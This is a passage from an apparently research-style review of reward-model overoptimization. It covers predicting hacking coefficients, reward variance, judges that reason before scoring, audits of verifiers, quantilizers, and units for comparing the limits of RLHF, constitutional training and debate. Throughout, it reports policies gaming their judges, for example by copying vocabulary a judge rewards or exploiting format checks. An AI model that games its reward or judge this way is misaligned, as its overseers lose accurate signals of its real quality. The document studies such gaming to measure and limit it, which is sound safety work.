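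Calculating $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 responses for each reward model, so the team looked for a small test that would predict it and compared 16 designs. The table shows how much of the variance in $\gamma$ (based on right answers) six of these designs explained for each of two policies.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | What counts | MetaMATH-Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
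| One, by a person | One, by an early GPT-4 | Right one scores higher | 3% | 1% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by an early GPT-4 | Right one scores higher | 18% | 12% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | Right one scores higher | 82% | 60% |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | Average over nine pairs | 41% | 32% |
| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | Average over nine pairs | 89% | 71% |
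| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | Every right one beats every wrong one | 94% | 84% |

The original RewardBench used the first design for mathematics, and it predicted almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written versions 407, so a reward model could separate right from wrong by style. Variety among the solutions improved prediction most, presumably because a policy under optimization also produces many kinds of wrong answer for the reward model to score. The same team's earlier *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also found that comparing one right solution with many wrong ones predicts results better than using single pairs.

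The highest figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the tests used the same 500 problems as the measurement of $\gamma$, and because choosing the best of 16 designs using only 14 reward models makes that design look somewhat better than it is. Kim and colleagues also found that the best designs for predicting $\gamma$ were not the best for predicting PPO results. One design explained close to 90 percent of the variance in $\gamma$ but 74 percent for PPO, while another explained 83 percent for PPO. They recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark but warn against tuning a benchmark to match it. In a smaller check with nine reward models, their design also beat existing benchmarks for programming and safety, though the safety result was noisy.

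A low $\gamma$ does not mean a late turning point, either. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise and has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, gold reward rises half as fast as proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, and never falls. This proxy's $\gamma$ is 1. If a second proxy's reward rises in a straight line while gold reward starts at the same slope, then flattens and peaks five-sixths of the way along the measured range, $\gamma$ is only 0.67. The second proxy has the better score, but it is the only one of the two that a developer can optimize too far.

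### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Overoptimization may not fully explain why accuracy is only weakly linked to PPO results. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training also depends on *reward variance*, how much the scores vary among the responses the current policy tends to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs gaps between them, because a response that scores barely above average is barely reinforced.

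Suppose a policy is equally likely to answer each of ten prompts right or wrong. Reward model A scores every right answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.49. Reward model B scores right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1 on nine prompts, but reverses those scores on the tenth.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| Reward variance | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| Right answers before training | 50% | 50% |
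| Right answers when B's policy reaches 90% on the first nine prompts | 52% | 82% |
| Right answers after unlimited training | 100% | 90% |

The figures assume the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, trained in very small steps without a KL penalty. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the log-odds of a right answer grow at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)\Delta$. Model A's gap is a fortieth of Model B's, so its policy needs 40 times as long to make the same progress.

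Multiplying Model A's scores by 40 would fix this case, and training software often rescales rewards. But rescaling over a broad set of responses doesn't help if most of the reward model's range separates good answers from nonsense that the policy never writes. Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, as reward variance falls, the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. They also prove that a reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, which might be one reason the origin of the reward model mattered so much in *RewardBench 2*. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy could produce a better policy than training on the true reward when the proxy's scores varied more.

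Low reward variance also makes the number of training steps a misleading measure of how much optimization a reward model can withstand. A policy trained against a low-variance reward model looks stable for a long time because it hardly changes. A fair test would have to compare reward models at the same distance from the reference policy, or at the same proxy reward.

### Judges that reason before scoring

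Judges that write out their reasoning give a more direct test of whether better evaluation means a more robust reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work on generative reward models, which are language models that state a verdict in words. In that work, models that reasoned first consistently beat models that answered immediately on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when policies were optimized against them.

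This description fits Raychev and colleagues' experiments with short stories, but the reversal there is less certain than the summary suggests because it depended on the choice of gold judge. The experiments do show that a better validation score didn't lead to a clearly better policy. In a study of judge hacking that reviews the same work, Wang says that the size of the reward model mattered most, even when it was already far larger than the policy. *CE-RM* (2026) attributes the gap between generative judges' benchmark scores and their usefulness in training partly to the habit of testing them on pairs and partly to poorly optimized criteria.

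Mathematics is a cleaner example because the gold reward is a known answer. Wang cites *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2026), which found that policies could still hack the more accurate model-based checkers, especially those fine-tuned for checking. Fine-tuning may make a checker more accurate on ordinary solutions while leaving or creating weaknesses on other inputs.

### A blind test of predictors

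The researchers found most of these correlations in data they had already seen. Wang tried to avoid this by choosing a predictor before testing it on new judges. The predictor was meant to forecast the plateau, which measures how thoroughly a policy learns to fool its judge on grade-school mathematics.

Wang compared eight candidate predictors with three baselines, including the judge's AUC before training, on eight pairings of policy and judge. The best predictor was the *calibration slope*, which measures how quickly the odds that an answer is right rise with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then saved the predictor and its fitted formula in a file, recorded the file's cryptographic hash so that any later change could be detected, and trained the smaller policy against three new judges, with four runs for each.

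AUC, the simpler measure, ranked all three new judges correctly, while the calibration slope got two of the three pairs right. AUC's predictions were off by 0.10 on average and the slope's by 0.19. But a random ranking of three judges is correct one time in six, so the test could hardly show which measure predicts better. The test plan also had no criterion for passing.

The slope's earlier lead was probably inflated too, because the slope was the best of eight candidates tested on only eight pairings. Wang notes that the slope mostly reflects how widely a judge's raw scores are spread. That spread differs between model families for reasons unrelated to robustness, and some of the new judges came from a family that the screening had not included.

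These predictors need gold data themselves, though not much. Wang measured them on eight answers to each of 256 problems, or 2,048 checked answers per policy. A similar audit has had some success in programming. Wang reports that in a preregistered experiment (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026), an audit before training tracked how often training later rewarded wrong programs. Neither study predicts how far optimization can go before quality starts to fall.

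### Why a judge's score can collapse while the judge is fine

A developer might instead repeat the test during training, and either stop training or retrain the judge when the judge's accuracy drops. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when a judge checks only one part of the task, such as a single rubric criterion.

Suppose an answer succeeds only if it meets two conditions: $F$, which the judge checks, and $M$, which it doesn't. The developer measures how well the judge's score separates successes from failures. Some failures violate $F$. Others satisfy $F$ and fail only on $M$, and the judge has no reason to score these below successes. If $q$ is the share of failures that satisfy $F$, then

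$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the judge's AUC for successes against failures of $F$, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is its AUC for successes against the other failures. For a perfect judge of $F$, the first is 1 and the second is 0.5, which gives $1 - q/2$. As the policy learns to satisfy $F$, $q$ approaches 1 and the AUC of even a perfect judge approaches that of a coin flip.

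In one experiment on grade-school mathematics, $F$ meant putting the answer in a box and $M$ meant getting it right. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42 to 98 percent and the success rate from 30 to 65 percent. The format judge's overall AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the judge still separated successes from unboxed answers almost perfectly. At values of $q$ this high, the overall AUC is compatible with any $A_{\text{own}}$ from 0 to 1, so it can't show whether the judge still makes that distinction. A developer who watched the overall AUC would have wrongly concluded that the policy had broken the judge.

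The overall AUC can also be higher for a worse judge. In an example using comments labeled for emotion, the judge had to check for the absence of annoyance, but success also required the absence of gratitude. A score that mixed the two was much worse at detecting annoyance than a specialist (AUC 0.57 against 0.68) but had a higher overall AUC (0.68 against 0.44). Cieślak and Łubiński chose this pair of emotions after seeing the data, to make the effect clear, so the example doesn't show how often the reversal happens.

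Retraining can then make the judge worse at catching violations of its own condition. This happened in every comparison in a study of electrocardiogram data, where the judge was retrained on the policy's latest outputs, labeled by overall success. More violations also got through when the judge was used to select outputs. Correct labels for $F$ are not enough to prevent this, because a policy that has mastered $F$ produces hardly any failures for the judge to learn from. Keeping old failures in the data prevented the decline. The same precaution makes sense for any developer who retrains a reward model in rounds. Pooling comparisons from all rounds, which worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, does roughly this.

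### Choosing where to stop

If no test before training gives the limit, a developer can use some gold data to find it. This is easiest with best-of-n, which needs no training and can use the same responses for every $n$. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that quality inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that select among responses in this way. It is therefore worth tuning $n$, and Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of what that tuning would require.

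Suppose the gold curve is $d(a - bd)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, so that it peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats. The developer collects gold scores for the winners of best-of-16 and best-of-1,000 on 500 prompts, for 1,000 scores in all. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, solving for $a$ and $b$ locates the peak with a standard error of about 10 percent in $d$. Stopping 10 percent too early or too late loses only 1 percent of the gain, because the curve is flat near its peak. The gold data are therefore affordable for many developers, and the larger expense is generating 500,000 responses. Yes-or-no human ratings carry less information than graded scores, so the developer would need considerably more of them.

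The turning point is harder to predict for reinforcement learning. The developer can fit the constants to early snapshots, but small errors in the constants shift the estimated turning point a lot. Both estimates also assume that the formula holds for the reward model being used. If the policy finds a new way to exploit the reward model halfway through training, it will not follow a curve fitted to the first half.

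Two other methods need no gold data at the time of use. One sets the KL budget near $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The other is the Scale AI team's test of how much a policy's answers depend on having the rubric in its prompt. The team needed a panel of stronger judges to confirm that its test stopped training near the peak. A developer who uses the test on a new task without such a panel has to assume that it will stop training near the peak there too.

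## Whether the limit can be compared across training methods

Ranking RLHF, constitutional methods and debate by how much optimization each withstands before quality falls would require a unit that means the same thing for all three. Every candidate unit fails for at least one of them, and most fail for debate. Training signals can still be usefully compared, mostly by how much gold reward each delivers.

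### What the limit depends on

Fix a training signal, a reference policy, an optimizer, a task and a gold measure, and choose a scale $x$ on which to count optimization. Let $G(x)$ be the gold reward after an amount $x$, and let $x^*$ be the turning point. For a margin $m$, withstandable optimization is

$$W_m = \text{the largest } x \ge x^* \text{ such that } G(x') \ge G(x^*) - m \text{ for every } x' \text{ from } x^* \text{ to } x$$

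The word "every" is there because gold reward can recover after a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among responses, where quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then improve. A run that ends before gold reward has dropped by $m$ gives only a lower bound on $W_m$.

For the best-of-n formula $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the limit in nats is

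$$W_m = \left(\frac{a}{2b} + \sqrt{\frac{m}{b}}\right)^2$$

because gold reward falls short of its peak by $b$ times the squared distance from the turning point.

Changing any one of the fixed items can change the answer. The signal includes the question put to the judge as well as the judge itself. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at once and rewarded the one it preferred, the policy exploited the judge faster than in the one-solution version, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The reference policy also matters. Over 150 steps against the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang's smaller policy lost 8 points of accuracy and the larger one lost 2. Changing the optimizer from best-of-n to RLHF moved the peak to a different distance in the three-response example. Results also varied by task, with rubric-trained policies declining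 much further in science than in medicine.

The choice of gold measure can matter most. *MEND* (2026) optimized an image generator against PickScore, a learned model of which pictures people prefer, and scored the results with several other measures.

| Updates | PickScore (optimized) | HPSv3, another preference model | Aesthetic score | Diversity of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.62 | −6.58 | 5.16 | 0.568 |
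| 50 | 23.15 | 2.93 | 6.15 | 0.271 |
| 100 | 23.47 | 3.02 | 6.21 | 0.252 |
| 150 | 23.65 | 3.31 | 6.28 | 0.240 |
| 200 | 23.78 | 3.34 | 6.22 | 0.238 |

The HPSv3 score had not started to fall by update 200. The aesthetic score started to fall at about update 150, though that drop is small enough to be noise. Most of the loss in diversity had already occurred in the first 50 updates.

### Two signals that trade places

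Even with everything else held fixed, the signal that can be optimized further before quality falls may not be the one that yields the larger gain in quality. Suppose two signals follow the best-of-n formula, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for signal A, and $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.4$ for signal B.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point | 6.25 nats | 3.5 nats |
| Gain in gold reward at the turning point | 1.25 | 1.41 |
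| Limit if a loss of 0.1 is acceptable | 10.3 nats | 5.6 nats |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 14 nats |

Signal A withstands nearly twice as much optimization as signal B in every row. But B gives more gold reward at every distance up to 6.25 nats, where the curves cross, and between 1.6 and 6.25 nats it gives more than A's maximum. B also needs fewer draws to reach its peak under best-of-n, about 90 compared with about 1,400 for A.

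B is the better choice for a developer who can measure quality well enough to stop in that range. A developer who has no gold measure and might overshoot to 10 nats would do better with A, which would still give a gain of 1.16 there, compared with 0.74 for B. If a product needs a gain of at least 1.3 to be worth releasing, A is unsuitable because it never reaches that level, even though it can be optimized further before quality falls.

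### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how much the policy's distribution over responses has changed. It works fairly well for comparing limits within one training method. Gao and colleagues found that the quality of two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence when both were optimized against the same proxy reward. KL divergence is much less reliable for comparing limits between methods, partly because reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n to achieve the same gain.

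A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can be large when quality is unchanged and small when quality has fallen sharply. Suppose an answer has ten places where the reference policy is equally likely to write "do not" or "don't." A policy that always uses the contraction, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence of $10 \log 2$, or 6.9 nats, and its answers are just as good. Now suppose that one reference response in 1,000 contains dangerous advice. A policy that gives such advice in one response out of ten, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats but is too dangerous to release.

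In Wahi's counterexample, the direction a policy moves matters more than the distance. A prompt has three equally likely responses, all equally good, and the proxy overrates the second by one point. One policy moves 0.28 nats by favoring the first response, which cuts the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15. Another moves only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as far, but exploits the proxy by slightly favoring the second response, which raises the average overrating to 0.40.

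KL does support one guarantee that holds for every training method. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, then moving $K$ nats can change the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{K/2}$$

With $M = 1$, a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can gain at most 0.22 points from new errors. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, which is the whole range, so it no longer limits the gain. Most of the experiments on language models go well past 2 nats.

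Methods that reach their limits at similar KL values can also differ in how much they improve quality. Wahi worked through a small example with five possible responses and three ways of optimizing: best-of-n, an idealized form of KL-penalized training, and a restricted family of policies that stands in for rewriting a prompt. The probabilities and rewards in that example imply that quality peaks at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.0 nats respectively, rising from 0.31 to 0.68, 0.67 and 0.61. With a different proxy, which overrated the most common response, all three methods made quality worse from the start.

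### Proxy score

Proxy score measures what the optimizer is raising. It works well for comparing two optimizers against a single frozen reward model. In that setting, Gao and colleagues found that results from best-of-n and reinforcement learning matched much more closely when compared by proxy score than by KL.

A limit stated as an increase in reward score can't be compared across reward models until the scores are put in common units. Doubling every score leaves a reward model's rankings unchanged but doubles the apparent amount of optimization. Dividing by the standard deviation of scores under the reference policy fixes this, but other problems remain. If a judge reports probabilities, its scores can barely rise once they are near 1, however long training continues. In debate, the proposer's reward also depends on the critic. If both improve at the same pace, the score stays flat, and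 a developer who used it to measure optimization would conclude that training had stopped.

### Bits of selection

An older proposal avoids units by using only the ranking. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggests asking what share of all possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one achieved. The amount of optimization is the base-two logarithm of one over that share, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates this with a default distribution, which describes what would happen without any optimization:

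$$\text{bits}(y) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } y)$$

For a language model, the reference policy is a natural default baseline, and the proxy reward ranks the responses. Under best-of-$n$, the share of reference responses that score at least as high as the winner is distributed like the smallest of $n$ independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The negative natural logarithm of this share averages $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$, which for $n = 16$ is 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits. A single unselected response already averages 1.44 bits, because any response ranks above some others by luck, so selection contributes about 3.4 bits. The usual shorthand, $\log_2 n$, gives 4 bits.

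This scale fixes two of the problems above. Measurements on it stay the same if the proxy's scores double, or if the policy starts using contractions and the proxy ignores them. It is probably the best common scale available for signals that score one response at a time.

But this scale is hard to use at the distances that matter for reinforcement learning. Estimating 20 bits directly takes millions of reference responses per prompt, and a heavily trained policy produces responses that would not appear in any sample of practical size. The scale can also have a low maximum. In the three-response example, the exploit ranks highest and makes up 2 percent of reference responses, so no policy can score more than 5.6 bits.

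The number of bits also depends on the default distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same achievement earns different numbers of bits. Likewise, a policy ten bits above a weak reference policy may give worse answers than one two bits above a strong reference. The essay also tries measures that account for how much better one outcome is than another, not just their order. One of these can be made arbitrarily small by adding an imaginary terrible outcome. Another grows tenfold when the utilities are multiplied by ten, so it has the same problem as proxy scores.

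Measuring optimization in bits also treats each response separately, although some tricks work on every prompt. In a production system that Wahi describes, a single prompt edit raised the share of explanations that met an AI judge's standard from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying vocabulary the judge rewarded. The system did not become more precise at finding defects. A shift of that size takes only about 0.7 nats (1 bit) per response, but the edited prompt applies the trick to every later input, while best-of-n sampling would have to find it again each time.

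### Quantilizers

Quantilizers use this way of counting to limit optimization. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents them as Jessica Taylor's answer to systems that maximize a flawed objective, such as making money on the stock market regardless of whether that causes a crash. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log(1/q)$, and no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before.

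That cap gives a guarantee without any gold measurements. Suppose the proxy leaves out some harm that can only lower true quality, and that the reference policy's actions do at most $k$ of this harm on average. Then

$$\text{true quality} \;\ge\; \text{average proxy score of the top } q \;-\; \frac{k}{q}$$

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better worst case under these assumptions. The guaranteed quality also rises and then falls as $q$ shrinks. If proxy scores are normally distributed and $k$ is a hundredth of their standard deviation, it peaks at 1.9 standard deviations above the average proxy score when $q$ is about 0.026, or 3.6 nats. At $q = 0.001$ it is 6.6 standard deviations below that average.

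This is the closest thing to a limit that a developer could compute in advance, but it is a worst case, and someone has to supply $k$. It also fails if the missing part of the objective can be unboundedly good as well as bad. In that case, Carey shows that only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. Carey's experiments with three simple games had mixed results. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three, and quantilizers earned more true reward than it did each time. But quantilizers clearly beat imitation in only one game, and not in pinball, the only game that met the theorem's assumptions. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the strategy in the proof.

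### Training steps and compute

Training steps are easy to count and useful for planning a run that repeats an earlier recipe, but they mean little outside that recipe. *MEND* used the same optimizer and the same 200 updates with three rewards and got three different results. Under PickScore, gains on other measures flattened. Under the preference model HPSv2.1, the held-out HPSv3 score fell between updates 100 and 200. Under an aesthetic predictor, the optimized score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other measure collapsed. Step counts are still a fair basis for comparing these three runs, because only the reward differed.

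Step counts can mislead when training runs differ in other ways. Kenton and colleagues ran their weakened judge without a critic against two versions of the policy, one prompted normally and one told to give wrong answers. The second version took longer to exploit the judge. The team attributes this to the policy spending about the first 20 percent of training learning to ignore its instructions. Measured in steps, the judge therefore appeared to withstand more optimization from the second version. Differences in learning rate also distort step counts, and DeepMind's debate runs used a quarter of the usual rate.

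Changing the scale for optimization can change the conclusion even within one study. In the first stage of Wang's experiment, the apparent effect of policy size depended on whether one measured optimization in steps or in KL. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model had already lost a third of its accuracy when, judging by the logged KL, training had hardly begun.

Compute is a useful measure because developers pay for it, but it is hard to compare across methods because training uses most of it up front, while best-of-n uses it on every prompt. A training run that generates 300,000 responses produces about as much text as best-of-64 on 4,700 prompts, leaving aside the compute for parameter updates. Training is therefore far cheaper for a product that answers millions of questions, and best-of-64 is far cheaper for a few hundred hard problems. Neither comparison shows how soon the judge's errors start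 to lower quality.

### Elo ratings

Elo looks like the natural unit for debate, and under ideal conditions it is the same scale as $\log n$. Suppose a judge ranks responses by a fixed score without noise. Best-of-$n$ beats best-of-$m$ whenever the best of all $n + m$ draws is among the first $n$, which happens with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

This is exactly the Elo formula if best-of-$n$ has a rating of $400 \log_{10} n$. Every tenfold increase in $n$ adds 400 points, and best-of-16 should be rated 482 points above a single draw.

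Real debates differ from this because the judge is noisy and the value of an argument depends on the reply. Ratings also assume that if one debater beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third. Three debaters who beat each other in a circle all end up with the same rating, however much training separates them. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles when they matched proposers and critics from different points in training. They had to check because the win rate in self-play can stay steady while both sides are still changing.

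Even a well-behaved rating doesn't show how a debater wins. A debater can gain the same number of points by finding better evidence or by exploiting the judge's bias toward capital letters.

### Human feedback, written principles and debate

RLHF and constitutional methods can differ only in the training signal. A developer could have people label a set of response pairs, have an AI model label the same pairs using written principles, train the same kind of reward model on each set of labels, and run the same optimizer against each model. Both reward models would score single responses, so KL divergence and bits of selection would measure optimization equally well for both.

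The choice of gold measure is harder. Verdicts from raters with the same instructions as those who labeled the training data would favor RLHF, while a measure of compliance with the principles would favor the constitutional method. The two methods also cost different amounts. Comparing them with equal numbers of labels tests whose labels are better, while comparing them with equal spending tests which method is the better buy. AI labels are so cheap that the two comparisons could easily favor different methods. If AI labeling bought 100 times as many comparisons for the same money, the KL budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend would grow by 4.6 nats, assuming that the labels were equally good.

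In debate, the proposer's gold reward depends on how far both the proposer and the critic have been optimized, so plotting it gives a surface instead of the curve that the other methods give. Gould, Martin and colleagues mapped part of such a surface with nested best-of-n on 28 questions. A training run follows one path across the surface, and a different balance between the players gives a different path and possibly a different limit. When one model plays both roles, as DeepMind's did, training it as a critic also changes how it writes solutions, so some of the proposer's KL comes from critic training.

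A critic can also lower both constants, with opposite effects on quality. When it exposes real errors, it should lower $b$, the term that eventually reduces quality. When it persuades the judge to reject right answers, it lowers $a$, and the policy learns more slowly. A suspicious critic might therefore turn signal B into signal A, which can be optimized for longer but improves quality less. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in runs with a weakened judge. Given a critique and a rebuttal, this judge started at a lower level but deteriorated about as fast as the normal judge given only a critique. The proposer trained with the weakened judge learned more slowly but nearly matched the accuracy of the one trained with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's rate of deterioration may matter more than its level.

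The amount of optimization that debate withstands depends on the rules as well as the judge and the task. One such rule is the word limit that kept DeepMind's critic from dominating.

### Curves without a common unit

Wahi's paper is the most direct discussion of the problem, although it compares training, selection and prompting rather than kinds of feedback. Wahi argues that methods cannot be ranked by name alone. Two methods can be ranked by their worst possible exploitation of a proxy only if the second can reach every policy that the first can. Even then, the search may never find the worst policy. Wahi concludes that the differences between methods do not form "an unconditional safety ladder."

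Developers can compare signals without a ladder, though the argument above is right about ladders. Changing the unit on the horizontal axis moves the turning point but doesn't change the curve's height there or at the end. A run that peaks at 75 percent accuracy and ends at 60 percent does so whether the axis shows nats, steps or dollars. Developers can therefore compare peak quality, and quality at the end of an affordable run, without a common unit of optimization. If one signal's curve is higher at both points, that signal is the better choice for nearly every purpose. If the curves cross, as A and B do, developers need to know where, and can state that in the unit of their budget, usually money.

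Whole curves describe only the conditions that produced them, so a developer can't use them to apply a limit from one project to another. A common unit would allow that, but no current method does. Matched curves are enough for choosing between signals on a given task, but they can't support a claim such as "debate withstands three times as much optimization as RLHF."

### A fair experiment

A fair test would start every arm from the same policy and give it the same prompts and optimizer. One arm would use a reward model trained on human comparisons, and another would use an otherwise identical reward model trained on AI labels of the same pairs. A third would use an AI judge alone, and a fourth would use an AI judge with a critic. A final arm, trained on known answers, would show how much the policy could have learned.

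The tasks should have checkable answers that only the known-answer arm has access to, and the team should measure accuracy on held-out problems. In DeepMind's runs, reward dropped much more from training problems to new ones when training used known answers than when it used a judge, so comparing arms on training problems would make training with known answers look better than it is.

Each arm should also get the same amount of tuning. Kenton and colleagues settled on their debate rules after trying versions with unlimited critiques, with draws and with frozen critics. They also tried two ways to improve the judge alone, the paired solutions and a format with numbered steps, and both did worse than the plain version. If debate needs a lower learning rate, the other arms should run at both that rate and their own best rate.

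The team has to choose the margin $m$ in advance, repeat each run with several random seeds, and continue every run well past its peak. It should log KL per response, steps, compute, and the rank of each proxy score among reference responses. For debate, it should log these separately for the two roles.

Nobody has compared the limit across training methods with human raters as the gold measure, because it would take too many judgments. When accuracy is near 75 percent, each arm needs about 3,750 independent answers for a difference of two percentage points between arms to be twice its standard error. Four arms with ten snapshots each would therefore need 150,000 judgments, which a program can make in minutes.

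| Study | What it compares | What it holds fixed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Judge alone, debate and known answers | Starting policy, judge, problems | Human feedback, written principles, equal learning rates |
| Wang | Eight judges and known answers | Training recipe, problems | A measurable early gain under any judge |
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Reference policy, proxy, gold model | A second kind of feedback |
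| Bai, Kadavath and colleagues | Human and AI labels for harm | Prompts, reinforcement learning settings | The same starting policy |
| *MEND* | Several rewards for images | Optimizer, number of updates | Text, checked answers |

DeepMind's experiment comes closest to comparing the limit across training methods, and two additions would bring it much closer. A run with the judge alone at debate's learning rate would show how much of debate's resistance to quality loss comes from slower training. A reward model trained on people's verdicts about the same solutions would allow human feedback and debate to be plotted on one graph for the first time.
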